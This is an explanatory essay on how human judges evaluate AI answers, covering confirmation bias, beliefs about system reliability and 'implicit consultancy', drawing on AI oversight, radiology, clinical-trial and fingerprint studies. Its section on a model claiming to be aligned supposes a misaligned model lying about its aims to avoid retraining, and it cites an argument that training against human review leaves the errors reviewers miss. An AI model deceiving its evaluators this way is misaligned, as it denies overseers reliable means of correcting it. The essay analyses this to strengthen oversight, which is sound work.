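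The log-odds argument can still hold even when sources are bad, because a judge who knows that the web often supports wrong answers will give little weight to support found there. Confidence in wrong answers rises on average only if judges overestimate the reliability of their sources or their own skill at searching.

Suppose the judge in the example thinks a search would expose 40% of wrong answers, but it exposes only 10%. After a search that finds nothing, the judge's confidence that the answer is right rises from 75% to 82%, when it should have stayed at 75%. For wrong answers, the judge's log-odds that the answer is right now rise by an average of 0.23. In this example, they rise on average whenever the search exposes fewer than about 23% of wrong answers.

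A judge can make this mistake without favouring the AI's answer. They could search for both options with equal care and still overestimate the value of finding no contradiction, whichever option the AI had chosen. The problem is that they don't know how little a 20-minute search can find, and searching more even-handedly, as the term "confirmation bias" would suggest, wouldn't fix that. To distinguish this error from confirmation bias, researchers could ask judges before each search how likely they would be to find a contradiction if the answer were wrong, then compare these estimates with how often judges found one when the answer was wrong.

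Judges may also have become more confident in the AI's answer during the research for reasons unrelated to what they found. By the estimates above, they were only 69% confident after reading the answer, but someone with no view of their own should be 75% confident in an answer from a system that is 75% accurate. If judges later decided to trust the system's track record, their confidence would rise from 69% to 75%, which would account for about two thirds of the estimated rise for wrong answers.

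One judge described something like this after failing to understand a legal question. They felt they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", since AI is usually correct. The system's record is a reason to trust its answer, but it was an equally good reason before the research began. A judge who had already taken the record into account would be counting the same evidence twice if they cited it again after their research found nothing useful.

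Counting every probability below 1% as 1% could also have had a small effect, because the averages would leave out part of the drop when a judge found decisive evidence against the AI. This would matter only if many judges became almost certain that the AI was wrong.

### Do people search for support?

Studies of web searches are mixed on whether people look mainly for evidence that favours what they already believe. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* reports a study in which online search reduced belief in misinformation on average. The people it helped were those already inclined to believe the misinformation, who should have been the hardest to correct if they were searching for support. However, the researchers note that asking participants to judge whether a statement was "objectively true or false" may have encouraged a more balanced search.

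*Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* compared a neutral group with two biased groups. In one of the biased groups, people with low information literacy spent less time on the results page than the neutral group and less often opened pages that contradicted their prior belief. People with high literacy did the opposite, and looked at contradicting pages more often than the neutral group. In all groups, searching changed people's beliefs very little.

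Judges in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues also had good reason to aim for accuracy, especially when they earned a bonus for it. If wanting the right answer is enough to prevent a one-sided search, the rise in confidence must have come from how judges weighed what they found. But wanting to be accurate may not help someone who doesn't know where an answer is likely to be weak. The first wave's instructions also required judges with time left over to check the AI's claims, which would direct their attention to its answer even if they didn't want to confirm it.

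The judges recorded their screens, so researchers could investigate this further by counting how often each judge looked for evidence about the option the AI chose and how often they looked for evidence about the other. Recchia and colleagues instead used the recordings to train a newer model on the searches of two especially successful participants, but this did not make the model's answers more accurate.

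### Ten people who never saw the answer

The experiment can show that confidence rose, but not that knowing the AI's answer caused the rise, because both randomised groups saw the answer. Testing the cause required a randomised group that did the same research without seeing it.

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who researched the same questions on the web without AI help. This group was not part of the randomised experiment or its preregistered plan. They averaged 73% correct, about the same as the judges who saw GPT-4's answers. Because the group was small and its scores varied widely, the true average for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. Seeing the answer could therefore have made judges considerably more or less accurate.

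| | Average score | Standard deviation | 
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistance (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |
| AI's answer only | 74% | 4 points |
| AI's answer and research questions | 73% | 6 points |

The spread of scores is more informative than the average. The two highest scorers in the unaided group of ten got 90% and 88% right, better than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers. The two lowest scorers in the unaided group got 50% and 58%, and 98% of the people who saw the answers did better than they did. If seeing the answers had not affected anyone's score, the chance that the two highest scorers out of 116 would both be in the unaided group would be less than 1%.

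One explanation is that seeing the answer pulled everyone's score towards the AI's 75%. That would help weak researchers, who could follow a system that did better than they would have, but hold back the best ones, who could have corrected many of its mistakes. For oversight, the loss would matter more than the gain, because a developer can get the AI's answers without hiring anyone but needs good judges to find out which ones are wrong.

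This explanation rests heavily on two people's scores, which were noticed only after the fact. Because the group was not randomly assigned, its members may have differed from the other judges in skill or motivation. The averages reported for the ten also don't separate the questions GPT-4 got right from those it got wrong. We therefore don't know whether the unaided group was better at avoiding GPT-4's mistakes, which is the comparison that matters most for oversight.

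A better experiment would apply the order test from the previous section to research. All judges would get the same questions and the same 20 minutes, but half would see the AI's answer before their research and half would see it afterwards. If those who saw it first finished more confident in the wrong answers, seeing it early would be the cause. Misleading websites and the tendency to overrate one's own searches should affect both groups, although judges who already know the answer might be more likely to search for terms that lead to such websites.

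### Research with newer AI systems

GPT-4 was already several generations old when the experiment appeared, so newer systems may affect judges differently. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar task at Google DeepMind. People used online research to decide whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. They could also use information from an AI judge that had searched the web, selected quotations, and reached its own verdict.

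On all 1,918 sentences, the AI judge was right 87.7% of the time and unaided individuals 75.1%. The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences where the AI judge was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of these, while a majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3%. In ten experiments with separate participants, the researchers varied what people could see of the AI judge's work.

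People relied too much on the AI judge when they could see its verdict and confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had selected, they did better where it was right and no worse where it was wrong. This comes closer to the missing comparison, since everyone could research the sentence but only some people knew the AI's conclusion. It suggests that seeing the conclusion, and not just getting the AI's help with finding evidence, can make people less critical.

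The Lojban judge's situation still differs in important ways. On these 280 sentences, the AI judge was less accurate than a majority vote of unaided people. People who assumed it was about as accurate here as on the full set would have trusted it too much even without confirmation bias. The AI judge had also chosen the quotations, so people who saw only those may have been able to guess its verdict. With practice, people improved until even the quotations stopped helping, and the versions that revealed more of the AI's opinion made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues therefore caution that the best kind of assistance can change as judges gain experience.

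As AI systems become more capable, a search that finds no contradiction may also become weaker evidence that an answer is right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training AI systems against human review leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, a system could become more accurate overall while its remaining errors became harder to find. In the earlier example, a search that found a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers might come to find one for only 10%, the same rate as for right answers. Finding no contradiction should then not make the judge more confident.

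Even a successful search may have less effect on the verdict when the system is more accurate. If the system is right 75% of the time, the contradiction in the example lowers a judge's confidence in the answer to 43%, so they should reject it. If the system is right 95% of the time, the same contradiction should leave them 83% confident, so they should still accept the answer unless the search turns up stronger evidence.

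## Beliefs about how reliable the system is

A judge's prior belief about how reliable the system is determines how much contrary evidence they need before rejecting its answer. If that belief is wrong, they can reach the wrong verdict even if they weigh everything else correctly.

### How much contrary evidence a judge needs

Suppose three judges have no idea whether A or B is the better Lojban translation, and all see the system choose A. They differ only in how accurate they think the system is. They then hear from Lojban speakers who object to A. Each speaker reached that view independently, and each objection is four times as likely if A is wrong as if it is right.

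| Believed accuracy | Likelihood ratio of the answer | Confidence in A after the answer | After one objection | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 27% | 9% | 2% |
| 75% | 3 | 75% | 43% | 16% | 4% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% | 83% | 54% | 23% |

Judges who believe the system is right 60% or 75% of the time should reject A after one objection. Judges who believe it is right 95% of the time should reject A only after three objections.

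Differences in believed accuracy matter most near the top of the scale. Raising the believed accuracy from 60% to 75% doubles the contrary evidence a judge needs to reject the system's answer, but raising it from 95% to 99% multiplies it by more than five. Mistaking a 95% system for a 99% one therefore distorts a judge's verdicts more than mistaking a 60% system for a 75% one.

### When a strong belief is mistaken

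In the earlier web search example, judges found a contradiction for 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 answers from each of two systems to show the harm a mistaken belief about reliability does.

| True accuracy | Right answers contradicted | Wrong answers contradicted | Contradicted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 of 950 | 20 of 50 | 83% |
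| 75% | 75 of 750 | 100 of 250 | 43% |

A judge who correctly believes that a system is right 95% of the time should accept its answers despite a contradiction of this strength, because rejecting all 115 contradicted answers would catch 20 errors but discard 95 right answers. If the judge believes a system is right 95% of the time when it is right only 75% of the time, they will accept 175 contradicted answers, 100 of them wrong. In both cases, an observer would see the judge find a contradiction and approve the answer anyway.

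Whether the mistaken judge is deferring inappropriately depends on where the 95% came from. The judge had reasonable grounds for the belief if an employer quoted a false figure, or if the system started with a lucky run of correct suggestions, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. But if the figure describes how well the system translates Spanish, and the judge applied it to Lojban without asking whether it carries over, the judge went beyond the evidence.

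### Sceptics and enthusiasts

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's existing opinions about AI predict how well they check its output. They had 2,784 online workers review greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables with a suggested value for each, and marked the values correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first three were either all correct or all incorrect, and the researchers scored the workers on the other seven, four of which were incorrect. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation.

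Workers who were more sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong values than those who favoured automation and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values. Favourable attitudes were still linked to lower accuracy after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. They show the size of these differences only in graphs, but they call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. Workers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who favoured automation.

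The sceptics may have been more accurate mainly because most of the suggestions were wrong, which favoured anyone inclined to reject them. Four of the seven values were wrong, so a worker who rejected every value would have scored 57% and one who accepted every value 43%. The invented figures below show how a more accurate system could reverse the ranking.

| | Wrong values caught | Right values accepted | Correct verdicts if 3 in 7 values are right | Correct verdicts if 9 in 10 are right |
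|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 75% | 65% | 71% | 66% |
| Enthusiast | 65% | 75% | 69% | 74% |

The sceptic in this example rejects values more readily but is no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The experiment shows that doubt helps when a system is usually wrong, but most systems in use are presumably more accurate.

Beck and colleagues measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so the attitudes may not have caused the difference. Sceptics might be more careful readers, or they might have become sceptical after checking AI output closely and often finding mistakes. If so, making an enthusiast more sceptical wouldn't make them a better checker. The survey questions were also about AI and automation in general, not about how often this system would be right. Someone can dislike automation because it threatens jobs and still expect it to be accurate.

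Scepticism also does little to help a worker who doesn't know what to look for. Workers caught 82% of the values with an altered digit or similar slip, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Workers who accept a value also don't always believe it. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the others.

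The quality of the three opening suggestions had no detectable effect on later verdicts. Yet by Laplace's rule, someone with no earlier view should expect the next answer to be right with a probability of 80% after seeing three right answers, and 20% after seeing three wrong ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers either already held firm beliefs about the system or judged every table afresh. Workers may also have failed to notice how good the suggestions were, since they had to work out for themselves whether each one was right.

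### Trying to change the belief

Researchers can avoid the problem with measured attitudes by randomly assigning people to interventions meant to change those attitudes. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, asked 92 radiologists to rate each breast separately in 15 mammograms. A simulated AI system suggested 30 ratings, eight of them wrong. In one part of the study, some radiologists first watched a video about AI's potential in diagnosis, some watched one about its pitfalls, some watched one covering both, and a fourth group watched no video.

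The four groups' errors did not differ significantly. Across the whole study, radiologists gave the correct rating 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

This is weak evidence that beliefs about reliability don't matter. The study divided its radiologists among seven groups averaging only about 13 members, and three of those groups tested explanations instead of videos. The videos also dealt with medical AI in general, so a radiologist could agree that AI has pitfalls and still expect this particular system to be good.

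Telling people how accurate a system is should change their belief more directly, but people don't always use the figure sensibly. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with help from a machine's predictions. They trusted the predictions more when they were told the machine's accuracy, even if the stated accuracy was only 50%. On a question with two possible answers, a machine that is right half the time is no better than a coin flip (its prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1), so people should have ignored it. Perhaps any figure makes a machine sound well tested. When the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency, people trusted the machine about as much as if they had seen no figure. A later deception experiment, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), found no significant increase in trust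 from an accuracy statement and guidelines.

A stated accuracy figure may also lose influence once people have used the system. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) summarises an experiment in which people reported more trust in systems that claimed high accuracy, but less so after they experienced lower accuracy.

How much people learn about a system's accuracy from experience seems to depend on how large the differences in accuracy are and how researchers measure trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers with accuracies of 3%, 76% and 97%, and measured how far people's answers moved towards the classifier's. Every version of a more accurate classifier had at least as much influence as every version of a less accurate one. But *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020)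 found that a rise or fall in accuracy during the task had no detectable effect on how much people said they trusted the system. Some participants did seem to notice the change, since those who corrected the system and saw it improve agreed more strongly that it was updating correctly than those who saw no improvement.

### How far people move when the AI disagrees

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) recorded what people believed immediately before and after they saw an answer, which none of the experiments above did. Each of its 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave a probability that the person in each was over 21. They then saw an AI assistant's answer, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise the probability. The assistant was right 76% of the time. Half of the participants knew this, and the rest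 knew nothing about its accuracy.

Participants left their probability unchanged in 79% of cases. On average, they moved seven percentage points towards the recommendation, but how far they moved depended heavily on what they had believed before. The table compares their averages with the odds rule. The assistant said "over" for 82.5% of people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under, so the likelihood ratio is 2.75 for "over" and 4 for "under".

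| First probability of "over 21" | Recommendation | Average before | Average after | By the odds rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Over 21 | 2.5% | 31.8% | 7% |
| 40–50% | Over 21 | about 45% | about 53% | about 69% |
| 50–60% | Under 21 | about 55% | about 47% | about 23% |
| 90% or more | Under 21 | 97.6% | 77.6% | 91% |

When the assistant contradicted them, participants who had been nearly certain changed their beliefs more than the odds rule calls for, and those who had been unsure changed theirs too little. When it agreed with them, their beliefs hardly changed. Once participants thought it at least 62% likely that someone was over 21, an "over" recommendation had no detectable effect on their average belief, though under the odds rule someone who started at 70% should have gone up to 87%.

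Kovach and colleagues found a simple rule that fits these averages better than the odds rule, even when they let the odds rule give too much or too little weight to either the recommendation or the participant's own view. Participants acted as if "More likely Over 21" meant that the probability of being over 21 was at least 68%. Those whose own estimate was already that high didn't change it, while the others moved about 41% of the way from their estimate to 68%. They treated "under" as meaning that the probability of being over 21 was at most 41%. A modified odds rule described about a third of participants better.

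A judge who followed such a rule would gain too little confidence from an AI system's agreement. The system's answer would set a minimum for the judge's confidence, and two sources that agreed would leave the judge no surer than one.

The large movements may be more sensible than they look. Participants typically gave their first probability in about four seconds, and it was on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time. Someone who hastily put the chance at 2% may not have been that certain, and the disagreement may have made them look again. Agreement would also be weaker evidence than the odds rule suggests if some faces misled people and the assistant in the same way.

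Telling participants the assistant's accuracy barely changed how they revised their beliefs. The informed group read the overall figure in the instructions and saw the assistant's accuracy for each age group again in every round. But afterwards they estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% in the uninformed group. Because the information hardly changed how accurate participants thought the assistant was, the experiment can't show how such a change would have affected their revisions. Participants who thought the assistant more accurate did move further towards its recommendations, but they gave their estimates only at the end, so following the assistant may have made them think better of it.

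The participants' final verdicts were correct 66% of the time, up from 62% before they saw the assistant's recommendations. About nine in ten of them would have scored higher by always copying the assistant. Relying on it too little therefore hurt accuracy more in this experiment than relying on it too much, although some people did move too far toward its recommendations on particular faces.

Kovach and colleagues didn't test advice from humans, but they reanalysed an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) in which laypeople received identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI system. Participants revised their beliefs in similar ways under both labels, which suggests that the label alone matters little. Actual human advisers might still influence people differently, because they make different mistakes.

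### Overriding a system known to be good

People can also reject good answers without misjudging the system. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, had 220 people sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "cat", "oven" and "truck". After each choice, they saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. Almog told them, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time. A $5 bonus depended only on whether their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct.

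Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to hear whether they had won. Half of them knew that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The review had no effect on their pay.

| | Ordinary call | Call with a review of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 78.7% | 71.8% |
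| Correct final answers | 80.9% | 78.2% |

Expecting a review made people follow the AI less and get more answers wrong. In the group that expected one, 42 of 110 people said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of 110 in the other group. Fewer of them strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI (38 compared with 55), so some seem to have known they were underusing it.

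Almog calculated how often these participants' own answers were right on the images where they held back from switching to the AI's answer. They switched on 4.5 fewer images per hundred and got 2.7 fewer right. If the AI was right on 85% of those 4.5 images, it got about 3.8 right, and the participants got 3.8 − 2.7 = 1.1 right, or about 25%. They therefore gave up recommendations they knew to be 85% accurate for their own much less accurate answers.

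The 25% is a rough estimate, because a small change in either difference would alter it a lot. If the true loss in accuracy were 1.6 points instead of 2.7, which is within one standard error, the estimate would be about 49%. The AI may also have been less than 85% accurate on images where it disagreed with people. Given the overall figures, its accuracy on those images could have been as low as 73%, which would put the participants' own accuracy at about 13%. Even then, they would have done better to switch more often.

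Disagreement should also carry more weight here than on a question with two options. If the AI's errors were spread evenly over the 15 wrong categories, it would choose each wrong one only 1% of the time. Its answer would then favour the category it chose over the participant's by 85 to 1, compared with about 6 to 1 for an equally accurate system on a two-option question. The real ratio was probably lower, because a blurred cat is easier to mistake for a dog than for an oven.

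A person hired to check an AI system's work may face similar pressure. Someone who approves every answer can look lazy or unnecessary, even if every approval is reasonable. An employer who wants staff to adopt AI could create the opposite pressure, to approve answers. In either case, the judge's verdicts would misrepresent their beliefs about the system.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Judges usually learn how good a system is from questions whose answers they can check, and then rely on that impression for questions they can't. Suppose a system gets 98% of 900 easy questions right and 68% of 100 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 95%. On a hard question with two options, its answer has a likelihood ratio of about 2, but the overall accuracy would imply 19. One objection of the kind described above should lower the judge's confidence to 35%, but a judge who relies on the overall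 accuracy will still be 83% confident and accept the answer.

Gaps this large do occur. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI judge did far worse on the sentences it was least confident about. A developer who quotes only the overall figure leads people to greatly overestimate the system's reliability in the cases where they most need to be careful, even though the figure is correct on average.

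People also have trouble predicting which questions an AI system is likely to get wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge AI by what is hard for humans. People treat a failure on a task that humans find easy, or a success on one that humans find hard, as strong evidence of how the system performs overall. This would be reasonable for a human colleague, since someone who can solve hard equations can almost certainly do simple sums. But an AI system can fail at something easy and still be good at most other things, and in lab experiments this reasoning distorted people's beliefs and led some to choose poorly about whether to use the AI. Almog tried to prevent such overreactions by warning participants that the AI might miss images that looked easy to them.

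Seeing a system succeed on a hard question can lead people to the opposite mistake of trusting it too much. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) collected data on how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how well it will answer another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions that people chose to use them for. In an invented example, a weak model gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right. People see it fail and use it only for easy questions, so 90% of the answers they get are right. A stronger model gets 92% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right. People are impressed by it and use it equally for both kinds, so only 81% of the answers they get are right.

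The people in these studies had much less experience of language models than most users have now. The researchers who collected the generalisation data expected that people's assumptions might change as they understood the models better, and recommended collecting such data repeatedly. Judges may not learn from experience as ordinary users do, though. Someone who follows a wrong recipe soon finds out, but a judge who approves a wrong answer to a question beyond their knowledge may never discover the mistake and may even count the answer as another success.

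## Expecting an answer that has not been seen

Hiding a system's answer may not help if the judge trusts the system too much, because the judge may be able to guess the answer. Recchia and colleagues proposed this effect, implicit consultancy, as a subject for future research but did not test it. A web search for the term found no direct test by anyone else, although it could have missed one published under another name.

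### The argument and its weak points

The argument has four steps:

1. Judges can often predict what the system would claim.
2. They trust it on the question at hand because it is capable at other things.
3. That trust shifts their belief before they start checking.
4. A checking method that works for neutral judges may therefore fail for the judges who use it in practice.

On most hard questions, judges can't predict the system's answer. A Lojban judge who leans towards A may assume that a good system would choose A too, but that guess contains nothing new. Suppose the judge is 70% confident in A and the system is right 75% of the time. The judge should then expect the system to choose A with a probability of 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60%. Seeing it choose A would justify 87.5% confidence in A, and seeing it choose B would justify 43.75%. Until the judge sees one or the other, the right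 figure is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 43.75% = 70%

The judge should therefore stay at 70%. A judge who moves to 88% because they imagine the system agreeing has made a mistake, however accurate the system is.

Questions about the system itself are different, because someone with no technical knowledge can predict that a model will probably say its code works or that it has no hidden aims. The argument therefore applies to fewer questions than it seems to, but these include some of the most important ones.

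Recchia and colleagues suggest that judges may trust a model because they take being paid to evaluate it as a sign that it is extremely competent. But people hired to find faults may be more suspicious than most, and may see capability as a reason for caution, because a more capable model would be better at misleading them. Recchia and colleagues also mention that a judge's institution may want a positive result. That could bias even a judge who distrusted the model, so an experiment would have to separate this pressure from trust.

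A favourable starting belief is reasonable if most similar models have turned out to be sound. It causes an error only if it is stronger than the evidence supports, or if it leads the judge to misread the results of the checks. Recchia and colleagues point to the confirmation bias they reported in their main experiment, but the judges in that experiment had read the system's answer, not just expected it.

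Even if judges do start out too trusting, a checking method might overcome this if its evidence is strong enough. When a check produces evidence that is three times as likely for a false claim as for a true one, a neutral judge who initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should reject it, but a trusting judge who gave it 80% should still accept it. If the evidence is 20 times as likely for a false claim, both should reject it.

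### A model that claims to be aligned

Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who must determine whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned, that is, to have the aims its developers intended. The evaluator can easily predict this claim and may already have seen the model answer thousands of difficult questions correctly.

In a hypothetical version of this case, the evaluator starts out 80% confident that the model is aligned. Suppose 99% of aligned models would claim to be aligned, and so would 95% of misaligned ones. The claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, which raises the evaluator's confidence to only about 81%. If the evaluator instead treated the claim as testimony from a source that is right 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and their confidence would rise to about 99%.

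The last column of the table shows what happens if the model then fails a test that misaligned models fail ten times as often as aligned ones.

| How the evaluator treats the claim | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after the claim | Confidence after the failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| As something almost any model would say | 1.04 | 81% | 29% |
| As testimony that is 95% accurate | 19 | 99% | 88% |

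The second evaluator would approve a model that the first would reject. They could make this mistake without asking the model anything, by assuming what it would answer and giving that assumption the same weight as an actual answer.

A model's record of correct answers doesn't show that its claim to be aligned is reliable, because models are almost as likely to make that claim when it is false. On ordinary questions, an accurate system tends to choose the right option, so its choice is evidence. But a misaligned model might claim to be aligned to avoid being retrained, because it is wrong about its own aims, or because it learned in training that this is the expected reply. How often the claim is true therefore depends almost entirely on what share of models are aligned. If only 30% were aligned, the claim would be true about 31% of the time, even if every model got 95% of law and surgery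 questions right.

The record by itself isn't much evidence of alignment either, since a capable misaligned model could answer those questions equally well. Other parts of a model's history might be more useful. For example, if the model had often reported mistakes it could have hidden, and misaligned models do this less often, the evaluator should count that in its favour.

If the model unexpectedly said it was misaligned, the evaluator would learn much more. On the figures above, 1% of aligned models and 5% of misaligned ones would fail to claim alignment, so the evaluator's confidence that the model is aligned should drop from 80% to 44%.

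An evaluator who wrote this calculation down would probably notice that treating the claim as 95% accurate is a mistake. But trust may influence evaluators before they have reasoned about it, and nobody has measured how much it affects people who evaluate AI models. The closest evidence comes from medicine and forensic science.

### Assessors who know the treatment

In some clinical trials, the people who assess patients' outcomes know which patients received the new treatment. They don't know the outcomes in advance, but they may expect those patients to do better. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 21 trials with 4,391 patients in which blinded assessors, who didn't know the treatment, and unblinded assessors, who did, both judged the same outcome. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether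 a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was.

The researchers compared odds ratios, which in these trials were the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. A lower ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). Suppose both kinds of assessor agree that 40% of untreated patients did badly, and blinded assessors find that 33% of treated patients did. If the odds ratios differed by the average amount, unblinded assessors would find that 24% of treated patients did badly.

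| Patients | Bad outcomes, blinded assessors | Bad outcomes, unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 649 | 421 | 35% fewer |
| Control | 686 | 563 | 18% fewer |

Unblinded assessors recorded fewer bad outcomes in both groups, and were more lenient towards treated patients than control patients. A belief that the new treatment works could explain this difference, but it can't easily explain why they were lenient towards control patients at all.

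A few biased verdicts can distort an overall result. In the typical trial, changing the verdicts on about 3% of patients would have removed the difference between the two odds ratios. If an evaluation of an AI model works similarly, a judge who agrees with a neutral colleague in most cases could still reach the wrong conclusion about the model.

The size of the effect is uncertain, and the effect may not occur in every setting. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* cites reviews in which unblinded assessment exaggerated treatment effects by 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome. But *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combined four studies that covered objective and subjective outcomes together, and found almost no average effect (a ratio of 1.01). *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related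 harms* found no average effect on estimates of harm across 858 trials (1.00), even for subjective outcomes (1.01). Assessors who expect a drug to work may have no particular expectation about its side effects, which could explain why the estimates of harm were unaffected.

The study of harms also compared trials with blinded assessors to other trials without them, and such trials may differ in many ways. Hróbjartsson, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, argues that comparing both kinds of assessor within the same trial is more reliable. *The impact of blinding on trial results* likewise rates the evidence of exaggeration as moderate certainty when it comes from comparisons within trials and low certainty when it comes from comparisons between trials.

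Unblinded assessors may expect a treatment to work and also hope that it does, especially if they helped to run the trial. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no significant link between an assessor's involvement in the trial and the size of the bias, but with only 21 trials they could easily have missed one. The assessors also had no AI system's answer to guess, so their expectations were only about the patients.

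Still, the trials resemble the alignment case in one important way. If a treatment works, knowing who received it could help an assessor judge a doubtful wound correctly. But the trial is meant to find out whether the treatment works, so an assessor who relies on the belief that it does is assuming the conclusion. Similarly, an evaluator who believes a model is probably aligned may be right to interpret an ambiguous action charitably if they only want the most probable explanation for it. They can't then count that interpretation as further evidence that the model is aligned.

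### Fingerprint examiners and a computer's ranking

When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, a computer can search a database and list similar prints, with the most similar first. An examiner then decides whether any of them match. The computer gives no verdict, but the examiner can see its ranking. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, studied how the ranking affects examiners. The details below come from a longer report, Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*.

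In the first of three experiments, 23 working examiners compared 160 crime-scene prints with lists of 10 or 20 candidates, making 55,200 comparisons in total. They believed this was ordinary casework. The researchers put the true match at the top of the list, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, or left it out.

Examiners failed to identify the true match 26.2% of the time when it was at the top and 26.3% when it was at the bottom. The rates for the two positions in between were slightly higher, but the differences could be due to chance. Examiners spent longer on the match when it was at the top. Its position was more strongly linked to errors in quick comparisons, but examiners chose how long to take, so those comparisons may have differed in other ways.

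False identifications were rare, but they clustered in the first two places on the list. There were 49, or 12 after the researchers excluded lists on which an examiner had reported more than one match, probably by clerical error. Similarity could explain the clustering, since the computer puts the most similar prints first. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners made some of these errors even when the true match was further down the list. But an examiner could still have chosen the wrong print because it looked so similar, rather than because of its rank.

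In the second experiment, the researchers shuffled some of the lists so a candidate's rank was unrelated to its similarity. False identifications still clustered near the top, but there were only 31, and the analysis combined shuffled and unshuffled lists. Examiners missed more true matches on shuffled lists in this experiment, but not in the third. The results suggest that rank influences examiners, but it is unclear how much.

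The experiments also don't show that trust in the computer was the cause. People often favour the first item on a list, even when the order is random, and their attention may fade as they work through it. To test for trust, researchers would need a group of examiners who knew that their lists were in random order. Because all the examiners could see the ranking, the experiments tested the effects of exposure and expectation together.

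*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes the FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield in 2004, which followed a computer search. A later review attributed the error to both confirmation bias and the unusual similarity of the fingerprints.

### Expectations from other evidence

In some forensic experiments, people form an expectation from background information rather than from a computer's output. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested both kinds of information with 149 laypeople, who compared a photograph of a robber with three faces that a computer had supposedly found. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale of similarity to the robber, participants rated these faces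 4.2, 3.6 and 3.2 on average, respectively. But when they had to pick the robber, they chose the three about equally often.

In the other task, the researchers randomly attached personal details to the faces. Participants most often picked the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes before. This is closer to implicit consultancy, because participants had a reason to expect he was guilty but no score to follow. However, a history of similar crimes is some evidence about who committed a robbery, so considering it was not clearly a mistake. Participants also may not have read the details carefully, since only 21 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen.

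*A Biased Opinion* describes an experiment in which people compared fingerprints after learning the result of a DNA test in the same fictitious case. They had not seen anyone's verdict on the fingerprints, but could guess it from the DNA result. Their expectations influenced them more when the comparison was harder. If this also applies to AI oversight, expectations would influence judges most on questions they struggle to answer themselves.

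### Separating expectation from exposure

Recchia and colleagues suggest that researchers could imitate a judge's prior trust by showing judges the system's answer before testing an oversight method. This would be easy, but it wouldn't test whether hiding the answer helps, because the judges would already have seen it. A better experiment would separately vary whether judges can guess the answer and whether they see it.

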